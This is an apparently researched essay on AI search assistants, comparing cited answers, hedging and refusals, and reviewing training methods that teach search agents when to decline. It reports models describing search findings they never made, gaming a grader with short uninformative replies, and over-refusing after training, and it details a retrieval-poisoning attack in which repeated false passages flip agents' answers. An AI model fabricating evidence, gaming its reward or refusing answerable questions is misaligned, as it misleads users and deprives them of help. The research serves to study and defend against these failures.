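| Ordinary Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a link in the summary | 1% |
| Rating trust in answers (Ding and colleagues) | Hovering over a citation to see its address | 9.8% |
| Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Answering hard questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 25.8% |
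| Answering questions while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 63.8% |

The studies count checks in different ways, but people check more when the task is to get something right, and more still when they have to explain themselves as they go. Ordinary use has neither pressure, so people probably check less at home than in the experiments. Individuals also vary widely. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one for every question that had any.

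### What an unopened link does

Links can make an answer look more reliable even if nobody opens them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this by asking 4,927 American adults to rate Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Participants rated answers with an invalid reference almost the same as answers with only valid ones.

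The increase in trust is tiny. In the test of invalid references, the researchers replaced only one link in each of the seven altered answers. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. The text stayed the same, so a reader who found a dead link still had little reason to think that the answer was false. The experiment shows that people don't notice or don't mind one bad link, but not that they would miss a false statement.

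One answer happened to contain a false statement. Google's reply about how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as cutting tax rates, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link would have seen the problem in the headline. Yet this was one of only three answers, out of nine, for which references significantly raised trust.

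Ding and colleagues gave some answers relevant citations, some answers citations taken at random from other people's questions, and some answers none. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted random citations less than relevant ones, so some of them were paying attention. When they hovered over a random citation, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, which wasn't significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. This suggests that a random citation no longer increases trust once someone looks at it.

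That is mildly encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Participants checked only 193 answers, and not all of those had random citations. Hovering showed them only a web address, not the page. People who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, so the check may not have caused the lower rating. The chatbot also wrote the answers in the usual way, so most were probably right even when their citations were random, and distrusting a right answer because of an irrelevant link doesn't count as catching an error.

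Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Icons representing sources made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 out of 5 compared with 3.78. One of the wrong answers gave the maximum daily dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, as 7,400 mg, about three times the 2,400 mg in the correct version. The experiment doesn't test whether people check sources, because they couldn't click on them in a screenshot, but it does show how badly people judge an answer just by reading it.

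### Does marking uncertainty work better?

A model that hedges could show readers which statements need checking. Li and Aral tested a version of this by colouring statements green if Google had found similar content online and orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points. According to the paper's summary, this happened whether the confidence shown was high or low. That would be a problem for hedging, because even reassuring marks would lower trust.

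The experiment can't isolate the effect of green marks, because no group saw them alone. Answers had either both colours or only orange, and those with only orange scored 0.34 points lower. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the average drop came from the answers with only orange marks. The researchers had put orange marks on claims that conflicted with evidence online, so lower trust in those answers was appropriate.

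In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated answers as less accurate when a label showed low confidence rather than high (3.62 versus 3.77). The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the labels helped only if they were accurate. Kale found that search tends to make models overconfident, so accurate labels are harder to produce.

### When readers have to get the answer right

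The best evidence that citations expose errors comes from an online experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had Theta answer incorrectly half the time. Its reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

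| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources on their own made people more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones, which is what supporters of citation hope for. An explanation on its own made people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike.

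Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, though, so the second and fourth rows are closer to real use. Adding sources to an explanation raised the share of people who avoided Theta's error from 17.2% to 23.1%, so more than three-quarters still gave the wrong answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two-thirds of the answers given with sources were wrong.

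Opening the links helped somewhat. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they already were. Nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still answered incorrectly, even though the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

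These results can replace the invented acceptance rates in the earlier formula for the answering threshold. With λ = 3, sources lower the threshold from about 76% to 74% for an answer with an explanation, and from 78% to 74% for an answer without one.

These results give little support to the worry that citations make readers more gullible and should therefore raise the threshold. But the drop of two to four points is far smaller than the ten points in the invented example of readers who check. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact numbers, because some participants would have given the same answer as Theta anyway, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

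### Why the trust ratings and the answers disagree

Li and Aral's results look bad for citations and Kim's look fairly good, partly because rating an answer differs from deciding whether to accept it. Kim's participants did both. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised their rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but the share who accepted the answer fell from 78% to 68%. Sources can make a false answer look better supported and still lead more people to reject it, so higher trust ratings alone don't show that citations mislead.

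The two experiments also used different sources. Kim's links usually led to pages that could correct Theta's errors, whereas Li and Aral's altered links were broken or irrelevant and mostly accompanied accurate text. Neither experiment deliberately paired a false answer with a page that supports it, such as Microsoft's listing of Kalai's thesis. Real search results include all of these cases, but Kim's experiment covers only the most favourable one.

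### When everyone reads the evidence

If the main problem is that people don't open links, a system could show them the evidence directly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of them were wrong. One group got the whole article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third got an AI's explanation of why the detail was right or wrong. The researchers excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the evidence, so the results cover only cases where people looked at it.

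They report overall accuracy and how often people accepted the details. Together these imply roughly the following rates.

| Evidence | Errors caught | Right details accepted | Time per detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 91% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% | 25 seconds |

People who read the original text caught most of the errors. The task was easier than Kim's, because the article always contained the answer and some errors were obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Even so, the result favours GopherCite's approach of printing the supporting passage next to the answer. The paragraphs were quicker to check than the whole article and about as useful, except that people who saw only the paragraphs were more likely to reject correct details. For details that summarized a larger part of the article, people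 with the whole article seemed to do slightly better.

The AI explanations did much worse at exposing errors. The AI had been told to justify each detail, so it often defended wrong ones, and a more neutral explanation might have done less damage. But a chatbot that paraphrases its source has a similar weakness, because a reader who sees only the paraphrase can't tell whether the chatbot misread it.

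This is an argument for better citations, but checking them would still take time, and half a minute is a lot to spend on every statement in a long answer. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush.

### A cited answer or a refusal?

None of these experiments compared a cited answer with a refusal, which is the choice in dispute. A few recent studies have looked at refusals, but not at cited answers.

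Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each. All of them saw correct and false answers, and most also saw refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, with false answers in between, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When a system sometimes refused, people didn't think its other answers were more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Training a model on users' satisfaction would therefore teach it to guess. But satisfaction doesn't measure what people end up believing, and the refusals in this study were a single sentence with, at most, a brief reason.

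*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much advice people accepted from an AI while making a series of personal finance decisions. The AI either always gave advice or sometimes abstained, and the researchers told participants which policy it followed. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain and kept the quality of the advice the same, so better advice can't explain the difference. If this applies to factual questions, refusals may do more harm to beginners, who also have the least knowledge to fall back on.

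Kim's experiment allows a rough comparison between a cited answer and a refusal. The researchers first had 50 people answer the questions without AI or other help, and kept only questions that fewer than half got right. This baseline of at most 50% resembles what happens when a model declines and the user looks no further. Accuracy was about 80% when participants saw a right answer with an explanation and sources, at least 30 points above the baseline, and about 23% when that answer was wrong, at most 27 points below it. On these figures, answering does more good than declining if the model is right at least about half the time and gaining a right belief matters as much as losing one.

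But the estimate leaves out users who look elsewhere or remain undecided after a refusal. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of a research assistant that explains why it abstains. Most welcomed this in high-stakes work, but one said they would just use Google, which may well show its own AI summary. Kim's yes-or-no format didn't allow users to remain undecided.

An important benefit of refusals may be that they leave readers undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could consult an AI were less likely to withhold judgement, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A wrong answer can thus give a false belief to someone who knew that they didn't know. A score that counts only right answers misses this harm because it rates a false belief the same as no belief. Kalai and colleagues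 find the same fault in tests for models.

A randomized experiment would settle most of this part of the dispute. Researchers could ask people questions that a model answers correctly about 90% of the time, and randomly show them an answer without sources, a cited answer, a hedged answer or a refusal that suggests where to look. Everyone could then search for as long as they liked before giving an answer or saying "I don't know". When the model was wrong, some links would contradict the error, some would repeat it and some would be irrelevant, in about the proportions that real search tools produce.

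The researchers would count correct beliefs, false beliefs and undecided people in each group, with a separate count for questions the model got wrong. If people who saw cited answers ended up with more correct beliefs and no more false ones than people who saw refusals, citing could replace most refusals on questions of that kind. If they ended up with more of both, the choice would again depend on λ, but developers would know how many extra false beliefs came with each extra correct one.

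## Can training teach a model both to search and to decline?

Instructions in a prompt can change how often a model declines, but they often make it withhold good answers along with bad ones. Developers can also change the model itself through training. Many search agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the model learns to say "I don't know" therefore depends on how the program scores that answer.

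### How a search agent learns

The usual method has four steps:

1. The agent tries the same question several times. Each attempt is a full run of searching, reading and answering, and the runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Most versions then divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.
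4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become likelier and attempts below it become rarer.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and it tries a question six times, producing one right answer, three wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is 1/6. The right answer scores 5/6 above that, while the wrong answers and refusals all score 1/6 below it, so training discourages each refusal as much as each wrong answer. If all six attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the question. A refusal can never score above the average, as a guess sometimes will. Training sets also usually contain only questions that have answers, so the agent never meets a case in which declining would have been right.

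In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how search training affects how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, declines to answer. They took multi-step questions based on Wikipedia and deleted the passages that contained the answers. Before training, the model declined 47% of these questions. They then trained it three times with the method used for Search-R1, an open search agent from 2025, and within 100 training steps it declined 3–14%.

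Not all of the lost refusals were justified. The models that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so most of that 47% came from general caution. But the training removed that caution without making the models better at judging when to decline.

Search-R1 answers even when it is told that its search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) changed a search tool so that it could return a message saying it had found nothing reliable, instead of irrelevant passages. On questions whose answers they had deleted, two ordinary Qwen3 models declined 97% of the time with this message, up from 23% without it. Search-R1 declined less than 1% of the time. It searched more and then answered, and in 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning described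 a finding it had never made. After four such messages in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." Search-R1 is built on an older Qwen model, so its training may not explain the whole gap.

### Eight copies of a false claim

Rewarding only right answers also teaches an agent to stop searching at the first page that gives an answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues left the true source in the collection and added short passages that all paraphrased one false claim. One question was when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. That was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but eight added passages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, found the false passages and answered 1890.

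Across seven released search agents and models with 3–32 billion parameters, eight copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that were right without them. A single copy, tested on fewer models, overturned 29–48%. Larger models were no more resistant, and Search-R1 did four to five points worse than the model it was built from.

The copies mislead agents mostly by keeping them from retrieving the true source. They fill the top results, and the agent stops searching once a passage states an answer. In three agents, the share of runs that retrieved the true source fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. With eight copies, the agents gave the false answer in 25–34% of runs that retrieved the true source and 70–85% of runs that did not. The agents often had no evidence except the copies, so their errors may not reflect the tendency NewsGuard has observed in chatbots, which seem to treat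 repetition as a sign of reliability.

More searching does not reliably stop a model from adopting a false answer. When Search-R1 was forced to search at least three times, it retrieved the true source in 29.5% of runs, up from 14.0%, but it still switched to the false answer in 55.5%, down from 64.4%. Agents often waste an extra search by looking up the false answer itself. Asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, Search-R1 saw copies of a false claim naming Tim Hanseroth, looked him up, learned that he does write songs for her, and gave his name instead of that of his twin brother, Phil, who wrote the song.

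### Practice with altered documents

Yang and colleagues also use the name EchoSpec for their proposed remedy, which trains an agent on collections they have altered in five ways. Each alteration has a known right response.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the true source | The original answer |
| Add copies of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add copies of the true claim | The original answer |
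| Edit the true source to give a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete the true source | Decline |

The true and false copies have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't learn to recognize the false ones by their style and has to look for the original source.

Agents almost never search past the copies on their own, so reinforcement learning would have few examples to reward. Training therefore starts with imitation. A larger model attempts the questions with a hint that names the articles to look for. The researchers keep the runs that reach the source or, when the source is gone, the runs that search at least three times before declining. They then remove the hints from these runs and train the agent to imitate them.

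The second stage is reinforcement learning with a new scoring rule:

- A right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the true source and 0.25 if it has not.
- Declining earns 1 if the researchers have deleted the evidence and 0 if they have not.
- A wrong answer costs λ, which they set at 0.1.

The agent also earns a small bonus for retrieving the relevant pages, regardless of how it then replies. This encourages searching without favouring answers over refusals.

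Once the agent has the source, the answering threshold is λ/(1 + λ), or only about 9%. If the question is answerable but the agent hasn't found the source, the threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29%. It rises further if the agent suspects that the evidence is missing altogether, because declining may then earn a full point.

### How a penalty can cancel itself out

The scoring rule works as intended only if the training method preserves the size of the penalty. The usual method doesn't, because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six attempts at a hard question produce two refusals and four wrong answers. The table compares a small penalty with one ten times as large.

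| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.1 | −1 |
| Group average | −0.067 | −0.67 |
| Refusal minus average | +0.067 | +0.67 |
| Wrong answer minus average | −0.033 | −0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| Refusal, after dividing | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Multiplying the penalty λ by ten multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so dividing one by the other gives the same final numbers. The developer's judgement about how much harm an error does therefore has no effect, and even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly toward declining. λ cancels exactly only when none of the attempts is right, which is common on hard questions.

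With λ = 0.1 and the usual division, the agent was declining 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average but don't divide, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

The same arithmetic probably explains an earlier failure described in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). An agent earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. When it hadn't first learned by imitation, it ended up declining 99.9% of questions. In a group with no right answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward of 0.05 count as much as 0.5 would.

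### What EchoSpec achieved

The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first row covers only questions that a version answered correctly without any copies, and the last row covers seven ordinary question sets.

| | Untrained | Rewarded only for right answers | Penalized for errors, no imitation stage | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the false answer, eight copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 69.4% | 28.9% |
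| Retrieves the true source, eight copies | 7.1% | 15.9% | 9.4% | 25.8% |
| Answers correctly, eight copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| Declines when the evidence is missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| Selective accuracy, ordinary questions | 41.1% | 37.2% | 42.4% | 47.1% |

EchoSpec halved the rate at which false copies overturned right answers. The penalty alone did not lower this rate, so the agent first needed training on examples of persistent searching. The penalty matters more for refusals. Without it, the agent declined only 20.6% of the questions with missing evidence, even after the full two-stage training.

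With eight copies, the trained agent still answers only one question in six correctly, compared with 27% when there are no copies. When the evidence is missing, it declines less often than the untrained model did. It also declines 27.8% of questions when the evidence is in place, so deleting the evidence raises its refusals by only ten points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learned this distinction better. After training, it declined 52.5% of questions with missing evidence, up from 5.0%, and 25.0% of those with the evidence in place. This is the study's best sign that an agent can learn to notice when evidence is missing, although it comes from a single training run.

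EchoSpec was less effective against unfamiliar copies. The Qwen agent switched to the false answer 19.0% of the time when the copies came from the model that had written the training copies, but 38.8% of the time on a second set of questions with copies from a different model. TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters, did better than EchoSpec against eight copies without any training. The switching rate was 22.8% with TrustRAG, 28.9% with EchoSpec, and 12.8% with both. But with TrustRAG alone, the model still found the right answer only 9.4% of the time, because removing false passages doesn't retrieve the true one.

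The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues point out that the live web also has changing rankings, pages built to manipulate search engines, and compromised sources.

### How much should declining earn?

EchoSpec needs questions whose evidence the researchers can locate and delete. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting the reward for declining according to how hard each question is for the agent. Their method, AWA-RL, first runs a version of the agent that never declines and estimates its chance *p* of answering each question correctly. Declining then earns

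1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.02 on a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so attempting the question pays if *p* is higher than the reward for declining, which happens when *p* is above about 25%. The program also lowers the reward during training if the agent declines more than expected, and raises it if the agent declines less.

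An agent that had first learned by imitation was then trained with a reward for declining that was adjusted to each question. On three sets of multi-step questions, it went from 55 right and 44 wrong answers per 100 questions to 53 right and 28 wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 for declining produced about as many wrong answers but four fewer right ones, though the two approaches gave similar results when the researchers made the agent more cautious.

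In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead use search only to grade answers. The model being trained answers from memory. The researchers collect web pages about each training question in advance, and a second model checks whether the answer contradicts them. An answer scores 0 if any part of it contradicts the pages and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

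Under that rule alone, the best policy would be never to answer. A second term in the training prevents this by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour, so the model tends to keep the answers it was confident in and replace the doubtful ones. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to give short, uninformative replies that contained few errors because they contained few claims.

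The results were good on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Qwen3-8B, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA, after training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, before training | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA, after training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

When told to guess, the trained model was as accurate as before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. It also learned to give partial answers. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). This is close to what people want when they ask models to give only supported answers, although this model answers from memory. However, the grader gives full marks to a false claim if none of the collected pages contradicts it.

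### When a search means "I don't know"

If an agent searches only when it can't answer from memory, its searches show what it doesn't know. *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called MASH. A correct answer gets a smaller reward if the agent searched more often than in its correct attempt with the fewest searches. In the strictest version, attempts that used search get no reward if any attempt at the same question was correct without it. After training, the researchers remove the search tool and count any attempt to search as a refusal.

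The MASH paper tests its training method on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With search available, the trained model answered 36% of the questions from memory and was about as accurate on those as on the rest. Its overall accuracy was 56.4%, close to the 57.3% of a Search-R1 agent that searched every time. Without search, it declined 85% of the questions the original model always got wrong and 19% of those the original always got right. Another method did slightly better, declining 85% and 13%, but it trains on a list of what the model does and doesn't know, which MASH doesn't need.

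MASH teaches an agent to recognize when it can't answer from memory, but not when a search has failed. If the agent searches and finds nothing useful, a wrong answer and a refusal both earn zero reward, as in Search-R1. *SAAS* (2026), a later design, has the same problem. It penalizes only unnecessary searches, and only when the final answer is fully correct. This avoids discouraging useful searches but gives the agent no new reason to decline.

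The MASH signal may also become less reliable as search improves. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that always supplied the right answer, every agent learned within 50 training steps to call it every time, even for questions it could answer from memory. They conclude that the agent learns to rely on its memory only because search results are imperfect.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

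Even random refusals reduce errors, so a fair test of these methods is how many right answers they lose compared with declining at random. The table shows this per 100 questions, comparing AWA-RL and EchoSpec with agents that had no incentive to decline, and Chen and colleagues' binary reward with the model before training.

| Training | Questions | Extra refusals | Right answers lost | Right answers lost at random |
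|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA-RL | Three multi-step sets | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| EchoSpec | Seven ordinary sets | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| Binary reward | PopQA | 47 | 2 | 10 |
| Binary reward | GPQA | 26 | 5 | 13 |

All of them do much better than chance, although EchoSpec's figure is partly due to better searching. Training can evidently teach a model something about which of its answers to doubt.

Results were less encouraging on DeclineCraft, the test about new things in Minecraft. Thakur and colleagues used it to compare three small models, which other researchers had trained to abstain, with their base models. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1 3B also became more cautious on both kinds of question. None of the three clearly beat the best combinations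 of caution and coverage among models without this training.

These results are consistent with the table because the two use different standards. A model can choose its refusals much better than chance and still do no better than other models that never had the training. The subject of the questions may matter too, since AWA-RL and EchoSpec were tested on much the same kinds of questions they had trained on. The model trained with the binary reward passed a harder test, because it had trained on ordinary chat requests rather than sets like PopQA, but it never had to judge search results.

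AWA-RL also did badly when another team tested it. Yang and colleagues ran the released model on questions with deleted evidence, and it never declined. In one of their two test sets, it guessed wrongly in 27% of the runs and was still issuing searches in 60% when it reached the limit of four. With a limit of eight, it declined less than 1% of the time. It also hardly ever declined on ordinary questions, although Zhang and colleagues reported refusal rates of around 19% for their preferred setting. The two teams used different prompts and search systems, and the released model may not be the version behind the published figures. Until someone explains the discrepancy, AWA-RL's good results show only what one team achieved in its own set-up.

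### The strongest models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 3–8 billion parameters. Companies don't publish the scoring rules they use to train their best models, so outsiders can only test the finished models. Chandradevan and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's recent large models. They removed the answers to 557 questions from a Wikipedia collection and ran each model with and without an instruction to reply "unknown" if the search results didn't support an answer. The table averages their two question sets. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

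| Model | Instruction | Declined | Right, from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 2% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 1% | 41% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21% | 26% | 47% |

Both models almost never declined unless told to. Answering from memory was often a good decision, because they got about a third or more of the questions right with no supporting passage. But they gave more wrong answers than right ones, although the automatic scoring probably overstates the number of wrong answers.

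The instruction made Opus withhold about 16 right answers per 100 questions and only four wrong ones, which is worse than declining at random. One possible reason is that Opus could detect when it was answering from memory but treated irrelevant passages as evidence. Across all models tested, 65% of wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage. Telling the two models that the search had found nothing reliable raised their refusal rate by only two points.

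A second recent test found the same weakness in choosing what to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Refusal rates varied widely when the right option was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36–49% of the time and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised refusals by an average of only five percentage points, and hardly any of the models declined much more often.

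Closed-book results are better. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that at least one leading model is very good at recognizing what it doesn't remember. OpenAI's training with broken tools also made a large model more honest about when they fail, but a failed search is harder to notice than a broken tool. Nobody has yet published a test of a model this size on EchoSpec's altered collections.

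## Which questions call for an answer, a search or a refusal?

A search settles some questions and doesn't help with others. The table gives a default for each kind of question when the stakes are low. The last column shows where the three positions (search first, decline below a threshold, answer only from sources) would disagree.

| Kind of question | Example | Default | Where the positions part |
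|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, stable fact | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Answer from memory | A strict sources-only system looks it up, and declines if that fails |
| Obscure but documented fact | What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | Search and cite | After a failed search, a threshold allows a confident answer from memory, but a strict sources-only system declines |
| Recent fact | What is the population of Paraguay? | Search, and date the figure | They all search |
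| Breaking news | Is this morning's rumor true? | Search, report who says what, give no verdict before independent confirmation | A sources-only system may repeat a hoax that its pages support |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Correct the premise if there is evidence against it, otherwise say that nothing turned up | A strict sources-only system needs a page that corrects it |
| Unknowable or future matter | Who will win the 2030 World Cup? | Say that nobody knows, and label any forecast as one | Searching first brings in forecasts, while the other two can stop at "nobody knows" |
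| Underspecified question | What is the capital of Georgia? | Ask, or answer both readings | Searching first risks settling on whichever reading has more pages |
| Disputed question | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Search, and set out the main views with sources | A system that treats conflicting pages as insufficient declines |

The reason not to search for well-known facts is cost. If a model gets them right 99.5% of the time, looking everything up at Google's price of $14 per thousand searches would prevent at most five errors per thousand questions, at a cost of at least $2.80 each. But on the older facts in Kale's test, search gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 333 more right answers per thousand questions, at no more than six cents each.

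A model should search for both obscure and recent facts, but the same trigger doesn't suit both. Low confidence can trigger a search for an obscure fact, because a model's confidence is often lower when it is guessing. It is a poor trigger for recent facts, because the model may be confident in an answer that is out of date. The subject of the question is a better trigger for these, since office-holders, prices and rules change, unlike chemical symbols.

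If a search for an obscure fact fails but the model is still 85% sure of what it remembers, the sensible default is to give the answer and say that it comes from memory.

When news is breaking, the right reply changes from day to day. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a video from late October 2026 that made an unfounded accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. When NewsGuard asked about it, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had debunked it, and the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft explained that there had been "limited reliable information available at the time of the initial query". That explanation is fair, but it is also a good reason for Copilot to have given no verdict.

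Questions about the future carry a different risk, because a search returns forecasts. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots commonly answered "who is winning" questions about the midterm elections by citing betting markets such as Polymarket. A reader can easily mistake these odds for fact, even if the chatbot cites them accurately.

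Search helps least with underspecified questions, because only the user knows the missing detail. For disputed questions, search finds plenty of pages, but they disagree. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory text is insufficient. That works when pages conflict over a date, since at least one must be wrong. When economists or courts disagree, the answer should describe the disagreement, which a refusal would hide.

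All of this depends on the model correctly identifying which kind of question it has been asked, and it often can't. The worst mistake is probably to treat a rule that changed last year as a stable fact, and election law has many such rules.

### Raising the stakes

The basic threshold, λ/(1 + λ), assumes that every wrong answer does its full harm. A reader who catches the error loses some time but isn't misled, and a citation may lead more people to rely on the answer in the first place. If a share *c* of readers catch an error and citations multiply reliance by *r*, the effective cost of a wrong answer is

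λ · *r* · (1 − *c*),

and this replaces λ in the threshold. (In the earlier formula, *r* stood for the share of right answers that readers accept. Here it is a multiplier.) With λ = 3, *r* = 1.2 and *c* = 0.1, the effective cost is 3.24 and the threshold is 3.24/4.24, or about 0.76. With *r* = 1 and *c* = 0.6, the cost falls to 1.2 and the threshold to about 0.55. These inputs are illustrative, as are the penalties in the table.

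| Penalty λ | No citation, no checking | Citations that readers seldom check (*r* = 1.2, *c* = 0.1) | Citations that readers often check (*r* = 1, *c* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 29% |
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 55% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 78% |
| 30 | 97% | 97% | 92% |

The formula favors caution because it counts the extra reliance only for wrong answers. If people also rely more on right answers, *r* cancels out and the 76% falls only to 73%, so *c* matters much more than *r*.

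The evidence on *c* favors the middle column. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an explanation cut the share of people who ended up with the AI's wrong answer from 82.8% to 76.9%. That gives a *c* of about 0.07 among people whose task was to get the answer right. Reaching a *c* of 0.6 would probably require a different design, such as printing the supporting passage next to the claim.

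The defaults in the first table change with the stakes. At λ = 30, a model that is 95% sure of a well-known fact should look it up anyway. At λ = 0.5, where the threshold is 33%, a labeled guess about obscure trivia is fine.

### When and how to vote

Questions about voting rules are a good test of these policies. The answer is nearly always on an official page, but it differs between states and changes between elections, and a voter who gets a wrong deadline may lose their vote.

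In the largest recent test, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven AI products about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

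In an October sample of answers from seven AI products, 13.9% of those about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven supplied the same number of answers. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

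Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website in an internal study and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them.

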